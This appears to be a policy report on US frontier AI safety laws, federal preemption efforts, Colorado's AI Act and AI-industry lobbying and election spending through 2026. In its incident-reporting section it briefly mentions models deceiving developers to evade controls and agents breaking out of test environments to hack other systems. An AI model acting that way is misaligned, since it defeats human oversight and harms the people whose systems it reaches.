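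New York's legislators kept or added several provisions that California's law lacks. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows a $3 million penalty for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. Large developers pay for the office, much as they would have paid for the Frontier Model Division that Wiener cut from SB 1047.

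### Illinois brings back audits

Illinois legislators also started from California's text, but they added a yearly outside audit. The Senate passed SB 315 by 52–5 and the House by 110–0 in May 2026, according to anintent (2026), a blog citing NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't need a framework or an auditor until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

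The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has fairly strict rules on auditor independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may require that this happen on its premises and that the auditor take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. It can also redact the copy it sends to the state, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General see everything.

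OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. This was a large change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and the advocacy group Secure AI.

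The trade group Chamber of Progress opposed the audits as "all liability and no standards". The complaint about standards is fair for now, because the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and AI auditing, a young industry, has few. California's abandoned audit clause had a 2030 start date to give the industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Illinois allows two years less. The liability is modest, though, since a company that skips its first audit risks a fine of at most $1 million.

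### What the statutes require

The table compares the three laws with the final text of SB 1047. The California column uses the signed version in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
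| Duty of care or liability | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no use or release of a model posing an unreasonable risk | None; a large developer must follow its own framework, and no developer may mislead the public about catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California |
| Content of the safety framework | Written by the developer, with tests that others could repeat; its quality counted in judging reasonable care | Written by the developer; describes how it "approaches" ten topics | Same topics, described "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
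| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2026 | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Shutdown capability | Required for copies the developer controls | None | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious risks; no contractors | No provision | Same as California |
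| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, but only for harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no harm needed | $1 million, then $3 million, with no harm needed | $1 million, then $3 million, with no harm needed |
| Rulemaking | A state agency could revise the compute threshold and regulate auditors | No power to change who is covered or what a framework must contain | A new office can write rules and consider further reporting duties | No general power; the emergency agency recommends changes |

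The biggest loss from SB 1047 is the duty to take care. That bill would also have let companies write their own protocols, but a court could have held a company responsible if it took too little care and people were hurt. Under the new laws, a company complies even if its framework is poor, as long as it follows the framework and describes it honestly. Injured people may still be able to sue under ordinary negligence law, which these statutes do not change. The new laws also omit SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, and none of the three expressly lets a state ask a court to stop one.

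The new laws are stronger than SB 1047 in one respect. SB 1047's final text allowed a fine only after harm or an imminent threat, but California can now fine a large developer for failing to publish required documents, lying about its framework or breaking it, even if nobody has been hurt. The state still can't fine a developer for inadequate precautions alone.

The coverage rule has also improved, because the new laws drop SB 1047's cost test. But a company with little revenue can still train a very powerful model on investors' money and avoid most of the duties. It must report incidents and publish basic facts such as a model's release date and intended uses. However, the main penalties in all three statutes apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law without facing a fine.

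Incident reporting survived in all three states, but it covers a narrow set of events. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A state might therefore learn that criminals stole a frontier model only after they have used it to hurt someone. One category doesn't require harm. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The 2026 cases in which agents broke out of test environments and hacked other systems might not qualify unless somebody was hurt or the agent deceived its developer in this way.

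The laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. A large developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, by default every three months.

### A floor that each company writes for itself

SB 53 requires a large developer to write and publish a framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects the model's weights. The state can then fine the company for breaking what it wrote. The law sets no threshold for when a model is too dangerous and doesn't specify which safeguards are enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

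The law gives a cautious lawyer a reason to make a company's framework vague. Suppose one company promises that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and that it won't release a model that fails. Another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". If both release a model without testing it, the first has broken its framework and can be fined up to $1 million, while the second has probably not broken its own.

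The usual example is xAI's minimal framework, which Bullock thought California had no realistic way to improve. The Attorney General could argue that a very thin document isn't "compliant", the word used in the penalty clause. But the statute requires a company to describe its approach, and a short description of a modest approach does that, so a judge would have little to measure the document against.

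A company can also lower its own standards without anyone's approval, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't forbid cuts to safety programmes, but it makes some of them visible, which may deter a company that cares about its reputation.

Audits in Illinois solve only part of this problem. The auditor checks whether the company has published what the law requires and followed its framework, and examines its internal controls. That should catch a company that promises tests and skips them. But if a framework is as general as xAI's, an auditor could truthfully report that the company had complied with it.

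There is a good case for letting companies write the rules. They know their models better than a state agency does, and testing methods change faster than statutes. A legislature that fixed a list of tests in 2023 would have included few for agents that can work alone for hours. Published frameworks also let researchers and legislators see which companies promise more, and a later law could require every company to match the best framework. Anthropic made a similar argument against premature standards in 2024.

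New York's law could prove stricter than California's. It requires a description "in detail", which a very general framework may not satisfy. Its new office can write rules to implement the law and might be able to define how much detail is enough, though a company would surely argue that the legislature required disclosure, not minimum safeguards.

### Enforcement so far

Only California's law was in force in 2026, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for its penalties, so any enforcement up to December had to come from that office. The fines are small for companies of this size. The full duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. Several violations could add up to more, and a public lawsuit might hurt a company more than the fines.

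Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the law works. Incident reports, risk summaries for internal models and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first yearly report on incidents isn't due until January 2027, and it will combine the cases without naming the companies. This secrecy protects information that criminals could use, but it also prevents voters from seeing whether the state is acting on what it receives.

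A lack of money could also limit enforcement. The California Legislature's analysts expected the emergency services office to need perhaps a few million dollars a year from the state's general budget, and the Attorney General's office to need at least a few hundred thousand if it hired staff to bring cases. New York and Illinois will charge the large developers for administering their laws, which makes it harder to weaken the offices responsible by cutting their funding.

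### Something to build on, or a harmless rule?

These laws may show that a weak rule can last and be strengthened. California passed a law that does not require audits. Nine months later, Illinois passed nearly the same law with an audit requirement, with support from two leading developers and no votes against it in the House. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required audits but never became law. In Congress, a bipartisan draft bill from 2026 closely follows the three state laws and adds licensed auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) shows, but it would also suspend much of what those states have passed.

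The similarity of the three laws may help them survive. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says they amount to a national framework, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork". For frontier developers, the first description is more accurate. A company that publishes one detailed framework, reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor would meet most of the duties in all three states. California and Illinois share some of the concern about a patchwork, since both bar their cities and counties from regulating frontier developers' catastrophic risks.

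The other reading is that legislators got these laws passed by removing whatever would have constrained a company. They removed the provisions that could have stopped a release or made a careless developer pay for the harm it caused. The remaining requirements largely match what the leading companies were already doing, as both SB 53 and the RAISE Act state in their findings. If a rule requires little that companies don't already do, they have little reason to oppose it, so its survival is weak evidence that safety rules can withstand lobbying.

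New York is the strongest evidence for this second reading. Its legislature had passed a tougher bill, and SB 53 then gave Hochul ready-made text to replace most of it. A weak law in one state can be a foundation for the next state's law, but a governor can also offer it as a reasonable compromise in place of a stronger bill.

The evidence on verification favors the first reading. Illinois restored a provision that California had cut, and the new audits are more than a formality for any company that has made specific promises. The second reading fits better for the duty to take adequate precautions, because no state has restored any part of that duty since the veto. Audits might eventually change this by giving auditors a financial reason to defend the laws, as Patashnik's account of durable reforms would predict. But auditors won't have any work under the Illinois law until 2028, and they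 will be paid whether the frameworks they check are strict or vague.

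## Executive action against state AI laws, and Colorado's rewrite

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, days after House Republicans gave up on adding preemption to the defence bill. A president generally can't displace state law by order, so this one directs federal agencies to sue states, list the laws the administration dislikes, withhold money and look for existing powers that might override state rules. Almost a year later, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still listed as an open question whether any of this would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute. By then, Colorado's own legislature had replaced the state's AI Act, the only state law the order names.

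### What the order tells agencies to do

The text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes three complaints. Fifty sets of rules are hard on start-ups, some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and some regulate business beyond their own borders. It then gives agencies these jobs:

| Tool | Legal power behind it | What had happened by late 2026 |
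| --- | --- | --- |
| A Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | The government's ability to sue over laws that break the Constitution or conflict with federal law | Created in January; the department joined one suit against a state and backed another |
| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | A statute setting out the duties of the department's telecommunications agency | Due on 11 March; still unpublished in late April |
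| No leftover broadband money for states on the list | The 2021 law that created the broadband programme | No rule on AI laws by 30 September |
| A review of whether other grants could carry a similar condition | Whatever discretion each grant programme allows | The order requires only an assessment |
| A Federal Communications Commission (FCC) inquiry into a national disclosure standard | The order names no statute | Not due until 90 days after the Commerce list |
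| A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws | The FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Proposed in July; not final in late November |
| A proposal to Congress for a national law | The President's power to recommend legislation | Published on 20 March |

Suing is the most ordinary of these tools. A judge who finds a state law valid will leave it alone, and the federal government can challenge an unlawful rule sooner than a company afraid of offending its regulator would. But the order gives the Justice Department no new argument. It tells the task force to claim that state laws conflict with existing federal regulations, few of which deal with AI.

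The department can also argue that a state is regulating interstate commerce. Courts have long held that a state may not favour its own businesses or burden trade between states far more than a law's benefits justify. Almost every state AI law affects companies in other states, but that alone doesn't make it invalid. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. (The earlier pork ban failed because it conflicted with a federal statute.) California's SB 53 treats developers the same wherever they are based, so it would be hard to attack on this ground.

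The department set up its task force on 9 January, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026). Its April intervention in Colorado seems to have been the government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, as Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) notes. In August the department supported xAI in a suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives the judge the government's view without making the government a party. Neither state law deals with catastrophic risk. The department announced another AI task force in November, but its job is to coordinate criminal and civil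 enforcement involving AI, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

The Minnesota case also shows how little the order's exemptions cover. The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and a state's own use of AI from preemption, but only in the proposal to Congress. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law, or Commerce from putting one on its list.

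That list would have no legal force of its own, but the broadband condition and the FCC inquiry both depend on it. The order requires Commerce to include any law that makes AI models "alter their truthful outputs", and any that may unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information. The second category is more worrying for California, New York and Illinois, because their frontier laws work mainly through disclosure. Courts usually let states require businesses to publish plain facts, but a company might argue that its estimate of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe is an opinion, which would give it a stronger First Amendment claim.

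The FCC inquiry overlaps most with the frontier laws, because the FCC would consider a federal reporting standard that preempts conflicting state ones. It also has the least obvious legal basis. The FCC regulates telephone networks, broadcasters and satellites, and Congress has never told it to regulate AI models. The order doesn't require the FCC to start the inquiry until Commerce publishes its list.

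### The broadband money

The order's largest financial threat concerns BEAD, the $42.45 billion programme that Cruz had tried to use in June 2025. About $21 billion is left over because the administration made states choose cheaper projects. Under the programme's original rules, states could spend leftover money on uses such as telehealth, job training and cybersecurity, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*. The order makes states with onerous AI laws ineligible for these "non-deployment" funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

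Federal law may give the administration little room to tie grants to state AI laws. Congress sets the conditions on federal grants, and courts expect it to state them clearly before a state accepts the money. The BEAD statute doesn't mention AI laws. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) told NTIA, the Commerce agency that runs the programme, that it could not limit how states used the money within the law's broad terms. ArcaMax quotes them calling any condition tied to AI laws "blatantly unlawful". They are the administration's opponents, but they probably have the better argument. NTIA's best reply is that it has some discretion over the remaining money. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reports New Mexico's broadband director as saying that the agency was running its next round of grants under an authority that gave it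 more freedom than before.

No court has had to decide, because NTIA has not imposed the condition. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that in March NTIA postponed its guidance, including the part on which states might be ineligible. In September NTIA said it would first pay to connect homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, and would deal with other uses once it knew the cost. That process could take 277 days.

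The sums are large enough to influence a legislature. One outside estimate puts the cost of the extra connections between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion, which would leave about $12 billion to $15 billion. Divided evenly among the 56 states and territories, the remainder is more than $200 million each, over twenty times an average state's share of the new money in Cruz's plan. A legislator drafting an AI bill for 2027 can't know whether passing it would cost the state that much, so the threat may discourage some bills even if it would eventually fail in court.

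But Republicans want this money too. Senator Deb Fischer of Nebraska told Roll Call that she hoped to use some of it for precision farming (*NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). Two other Republicans, Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, joined four senators who caucus with Democrats to demand the guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). An AI condition would almost certainly lead to lawsuits, which could delay payments to Nebraska as well as California.

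The order's review of other grants covers whether agencies could require a state with a conflicting AI law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts. A state that signed would suspend its own law in exchange for money, perhaps without a vote in its legislature.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 on 1 July, almost four months after the order's deadline, to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, the FTC would treat a company as deceiving consumers if it distorts a model's answers to serve an undisclosed ideological aim. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that this could include distortions a company makes to obey a state law. Because the FTC Act doesn't expressly preempt state laws, the FTC argues that a state can't force a company to violate a federal statute,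 as PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) puts it. On this argument, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts" with the federal scheme.

Suppose a company sells banks a model that scores loan applicants, and finds that it gives much lower scores to people from certain mostly black neighbourhoods. A state law requires care to avoid discrimination, so the company adjusts the model to reduce the gap. If it still advertises the scores as the most accurate possible, the FTC might say it has misled the banks. If the state law left the company no honest way to comply, federal law would prevail.

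But the company could obey both laws by telling the banks about the adjustment. The theory is therefore strongest against a state law that requires companies to change a model's answers and hide the change. Colorado's act instead required companies to disclose more about how they managed discrimination.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) argues that only Congress can decide to preempt these laws, and that Congress has tried and failed. EPIC also argues that obeying a state consumer protection law isn't deceptive, and that a company ignoring one would be more likely to deceive people. The first argument is strong, although a court could find that a particular state law conflicts with the FTC Act, which Congress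 did pass. The court would decide that independently, and an agency's policy statement could not settle it. The second argument is too broad, because complying with state law doesn't excuse a violation of federal law.

The digital rights group EFF (2026) also opposed the proposal on free speech grounds. It wrote that the FTC would judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that letting companies protect themselves with disclaimers would make this worse. The objection has some force because the policy is meant to stop governments from shaping model outputs.

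The statement was still a proposal on 29 November. Its main example was a Colorado law that the state had already repealed before the FTC published the statement, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

The theory poses little danger to the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which don't require a model to answer any question differently. A law that made developers stop their models from giving accurate instructions for a biological weapon would be more vulnerable, though even then a refusal doesn't give the user false information.

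### Pressure on Republican legislatures

The White House has also approached state legislators directly. *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, April 2026) reported that the White House was intervening in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked, and described its calls to legislators as a "whack-a-mole" approach in place of a federal policy. The White House needs no statute to make these calls, and courts have nothing in them to review.

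In Utah, state Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a frontier safety bill, the AI Transparency Act, that would have made large developers publish safety and child-protection plans. In February 2026 the White House told legislators that it opposed the bill and that amendments couldn't fix it. The bill died when the session ended in March. Fiefia argued that Utah should be free to protect its residents while Congress failed to act.

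Florida Republicans disagreed about who should regulate AI. Governor Ron DeSantis wanted a state law to protect consumers and children, and said days after the order that Florida had a right to pass one. The state Senate approved a bill, but House leaders preferred to leave AI to the federal government and didn't take up the bill before the regular session ended in March.

The White House probably contributed to the result in Utah, where it named the bill and asked legislators to drop it. The case for its influence is weaker in Florida, because House leaders there may have agreed with Trump without prompting. Most AI bills fail anyway, so a bill that failed after White House pressure might have failed without it. According to EPIC, legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and around 1,400 in the first half of 2026, and over 80 percent of the bills introduced did not become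 law.

Republicans other than the governors who had opposed the moratorium in 2025 also objected to preemption. EPIC's comments cite a November 2025 letter to Congress from a coalition of 300 state policymakers, and statements from the officers of the National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents legislators of both parties. But signing a letter to Congress is easier for a Republican legislator than voting for a bill that a Republican president has just condemned, because that vote may draw a challenger in the next primary.

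Democratic states were less vulnerable to pressure by phone. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days after the order, and Illinois passed its audit requirement the following spring. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, though with narrower bills than before. He attributed the narrower bills to earlier vetoes and other resistance, much of it unrelated to the order, from governors who thought the broad bills were too hard on the industry.

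The informal pressure may therefore have affected frontier safety rules more than the formal tools did. By late 2026, the Justice Department's known court filings and the FTC's proposal had targeted laws on discrimination and fake nude images. The bill that died in Utah would have given a Republican state a law similar to California's, making it harder to dismiss frontier safety as a Democratic project.

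### Colorado's AI Act

The AI Act that Colorado passed in May 2024 dealt with discrimination in automated decisions, not catastrophic risk. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, medical care or a place at a school. The companies that built these systems and the businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The businesses also had to assess a system's effects, tell people when it was helping to make an important decision about them, and let them appeal a bad result.

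When Colorado Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law, he said he had reservations about its effect on the technology industry. He said he would prefer a single federal approach and that legislators should revise the law before it took effect. Businesses complained that the duties were expensive and vague, and that a small employer using someone else's software had no good way to test it for bias. Consumer and civil rights groups wanted to keep the duties because a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether software caused the rejection.

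An attempt to amend the law failed in the spring of 2025. More than three months later, in August, legislators tried again in a special session, couldn't agree, and postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The state was probably not anticipating federal pressure, although Tech Jack Solutions suggests it might have been. The legislature voted for the delay more than three months before Trump signed the order, and the Senate had already removed the proposed moratorium from the tax bill in July.

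Negotiations continued, and a working group that Polis had convened published a draft replacement in March 2026. xAI sued on 9 April, arguing that the act violated the Constitution, including its protection of free speech. Proskauer suggests that the suit reflected growing concern that legislators might not change the law before it took effect.

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes the department's claim that the law would require developers to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion, and other protected characteristics". The argument rested partly on the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which excluded the use of AI to increase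 diversity or redress past discrimination. The state therefore appeared to forbid some kinds of unequal treatment and allow others.

That was a serious argument, though a judge might have struck out only the exception. The claim that the act forced companies to discriminate was weaker. A duty to take reasonable care doesn't require a company to equalise results between groups, but a cautious company might do so to avoid being sued.

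After the Justice Department intervened, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it. xAI would make that request once Weiser finished writing the act's detailed rules, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The concession was limited because it protected only xAI and the act was still two months from taking effect. Other companies had to keep preparing for it.

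Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast describes it as "notice-based", meaning it relies mainly on telling people when an automated system is involved in a decision about them. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". People can still find out something about what happened to them, but companies have less duty to look for discrimination before it occurs.

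Colorado would probably have weakened or postponed the law again even without the Justice Department's intervention, which came only twenty days before Polis signed the rewrite. The governor had wanted changes for two years, and legislators had already tried to amend the law twice and delayed it once. They also faced their own deadline, because the session was due to end in May and the act was due to take effect in June.

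The suits may still have affected the final bargain. Supporters of the 2024 act could no longer count on keeping it if negotiations failed, because a judge might block it. That gave them a reason to accept a weaker replacement. xAI's suit alone would have created some of this risk, and the department's support made the risk look more serious. It is hard to say how much more, because nobody can observe what legislators would have accepted if only xAI had sued.

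Colorado's repeal also meant that the administration avoided a court test of its legal claims. A ruling would have shown other legislatures either that they could resist or what to avoid. The department can still make the same equal protection argument against the next state that passes a similar law.

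## Lobbying and election money, 2023 to November 2026

AI companies barely lobbied the US government in 2023. By 2026 the leading ones were spending record amounts on lobbying, and they and their investors were also funding campaign groups to elect friendly legislators and defeat hostile ones. These groups were divided over regulation, and those that wanted stricter AI rules outspent those that wanted lighter ones in the 2026 congressional elections.

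### Federal lobbying

A company that lobbies Congress or federal agencies must file a quarterly report stating roughly how much it spent and which subjects it raised. The figures in the table come from TechCrunch (2025), Quartz (2026), Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

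| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | just under $3 million | about $2.2 million |

Older technology companies spend far more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta reported $26.29 million in 2025, over four times as much as the two combined. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported $16.62 million and Microsoft $10.1 million, according to Raw Story. The chip designer Nvidia increased its lobbying spending nearly eightfold in 2025, to almost $5 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also raised its lobbying budget that year, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

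OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying between July and September 2026, 61 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Roughly half of their spending since the start of 2024 came in the first nine months of 2026.

These totals don't reliably show how much companies spend on lobbying over AI rules. Meta also lobbies on privacy, competition and children's use of social media, and its filings don't have to show how much went to each subject or which side it took. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) puts AI lobbying at a record $130 million in 2025, but any such total depends on how the analyst divides the money between subjects.

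Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists in 2025, or 26 percent, had worked on AI, up from 11 percent in 2020. The count includes anyone who raised the subject even once, so a hospital's lobbyist who asked about diagnostic software counts the same as one who spent the year fighting state AI laws.

Sources also differ on how much individual companies spent on lobbying. For the first quarter of 2026, Axios puts Google's spending at $2.9 million, while Fortune (2026) puts Alphabet's at $4.13 million because it adds up the filings of several subsidiaries. For Anthropic's third quarter of 2025, Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports $1.01 million, while Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports $1.18 million. One count may include payments to outside lobbying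 firms that the other leaves out.

Federal lobbying totals omit state lobbying, which is their most serious gap for frontier safety rules. The contests over SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law all took place in state capitals, which have their own disclosure systems. The federal totals also leave out most advertising and research grants, as well as conversations with officials, which cost almost nothing. In October 2025, Trump cited a call with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as part of his reason for not sending the National Guard to San Francisco. The call wasn't about AI rules, but that kind of access could matter more than another million dollars of lobbying.

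### The campaign groups

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, launched in August 2025. It favors light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Leading the Future supports Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

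The strategy came from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes it as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who support unwelcome rules, and giving money to possible allies in both parties. Such a group could influence a legislator without spending in their district if the legislator believes it might spend there.

Meta also set up its own groups in 2025, including one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for state elections elsewhere. *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* (Urwin, 2025) says the companies shared the aim of electing allies who would block strict regulation. State elections are a sensible target for a company worried about state laws, but counts of spending on congressional races leave out the money spent on them.

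Public First, the main network on the other side, supports stronger safeguards. It launched a few months after Leading the Future and also has an arm for each party. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. According to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), Anthropic gave $40 million to a connected nonprofit, Public First Action. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. Even so, a gift that pays for staff and issue campaigns can free other donors' money for candidates.

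Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance draws support from AI-company employees and teachers' unions.

Published totals for this money vary widely because they measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and to nonprofits that need not name their donors. The $79 million in Sataua's article covers AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats. Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs had disclosed $72.3 million in spending to the Federal Election Commission by 6 November, with $27.9 million from groups favouring light regulation and $44.4 million from groups favouring stricter rules. A $250 million figure in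 some election coverage combines AI and cryptocurrency money.

Even official filings don't always show who did the work. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the super PAC sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleged this broke disclosure rules. Totals for AI political spending also exclude general political donations, such as the $25 million the Brockmans gave to Trump's political action committee. That donation may have won more goodwill in the White House than any spending on a House race.

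### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future named him its first target in November 2025, a month before Governor Hochul signed the act. The group said state laws like his would slow American progress and help China.

Think Big's advertising mostly attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that sells software to immigration authorities, rather than for the RAISE Act. Bores replied that he had left because of that work. The group probably judged that Manhattan Democrats would care more about immigration raids than about the RAISE Act, or that attacking a safety law would help Bores. His supporters presented the industry's money as a reason to vote for him.

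Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million, which is over two-fifths of what the two networks spent in the primaries. All outside groups together spent more than $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the year.

Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. Leading the Future had targeted Bores, but Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. It is also unclear whether the group's attacks decided the race, since Public First spent nearly twice as much and Lasher had advantages of his own, including having worked for the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler.

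Illinois passed its audit law in May, when the industry's campaign against Bores was at its height, and no House member voted against it. That suggests the campaign had limited success in frightening other legislators, though two leading developers supported the Illinois bill, so its sponsors had less to fear. The campaign may have discouraged someone from introducing a bill in a state that drew little attention, and there would be no record of that. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

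### The results in November

The industry became much more cautious after the primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races, although it had $34 million in the bank. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

Leading the Future and an allied group that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future also backed two House candidates who lost, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina.

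Public First had better results with Democrats than with Republicans. The winners it backed included Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado, and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who will represent San Francisco in the House. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. All ten candidates whom Gage lists as general-election targets of Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together or both lost, although most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

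Party probably explains more of these results than AI does. Nationally, both networks did well with the Democrats they backed and badly with the Republicans. Florida's 25th District fits that pattern, though one race proves little. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $260,000 supporting the incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 supporting his opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won by five points. Singer should have done better if AI money had decided the election, or if voters had been following each side's position on regulation.

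Success rates are even less useful. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that industry groups often give small sums to candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency group, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, and still advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. These donations may still be worthwhile, because a safe incumbent will vote on AI bills next year and may remember who helped.

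### Did voters care about AI?

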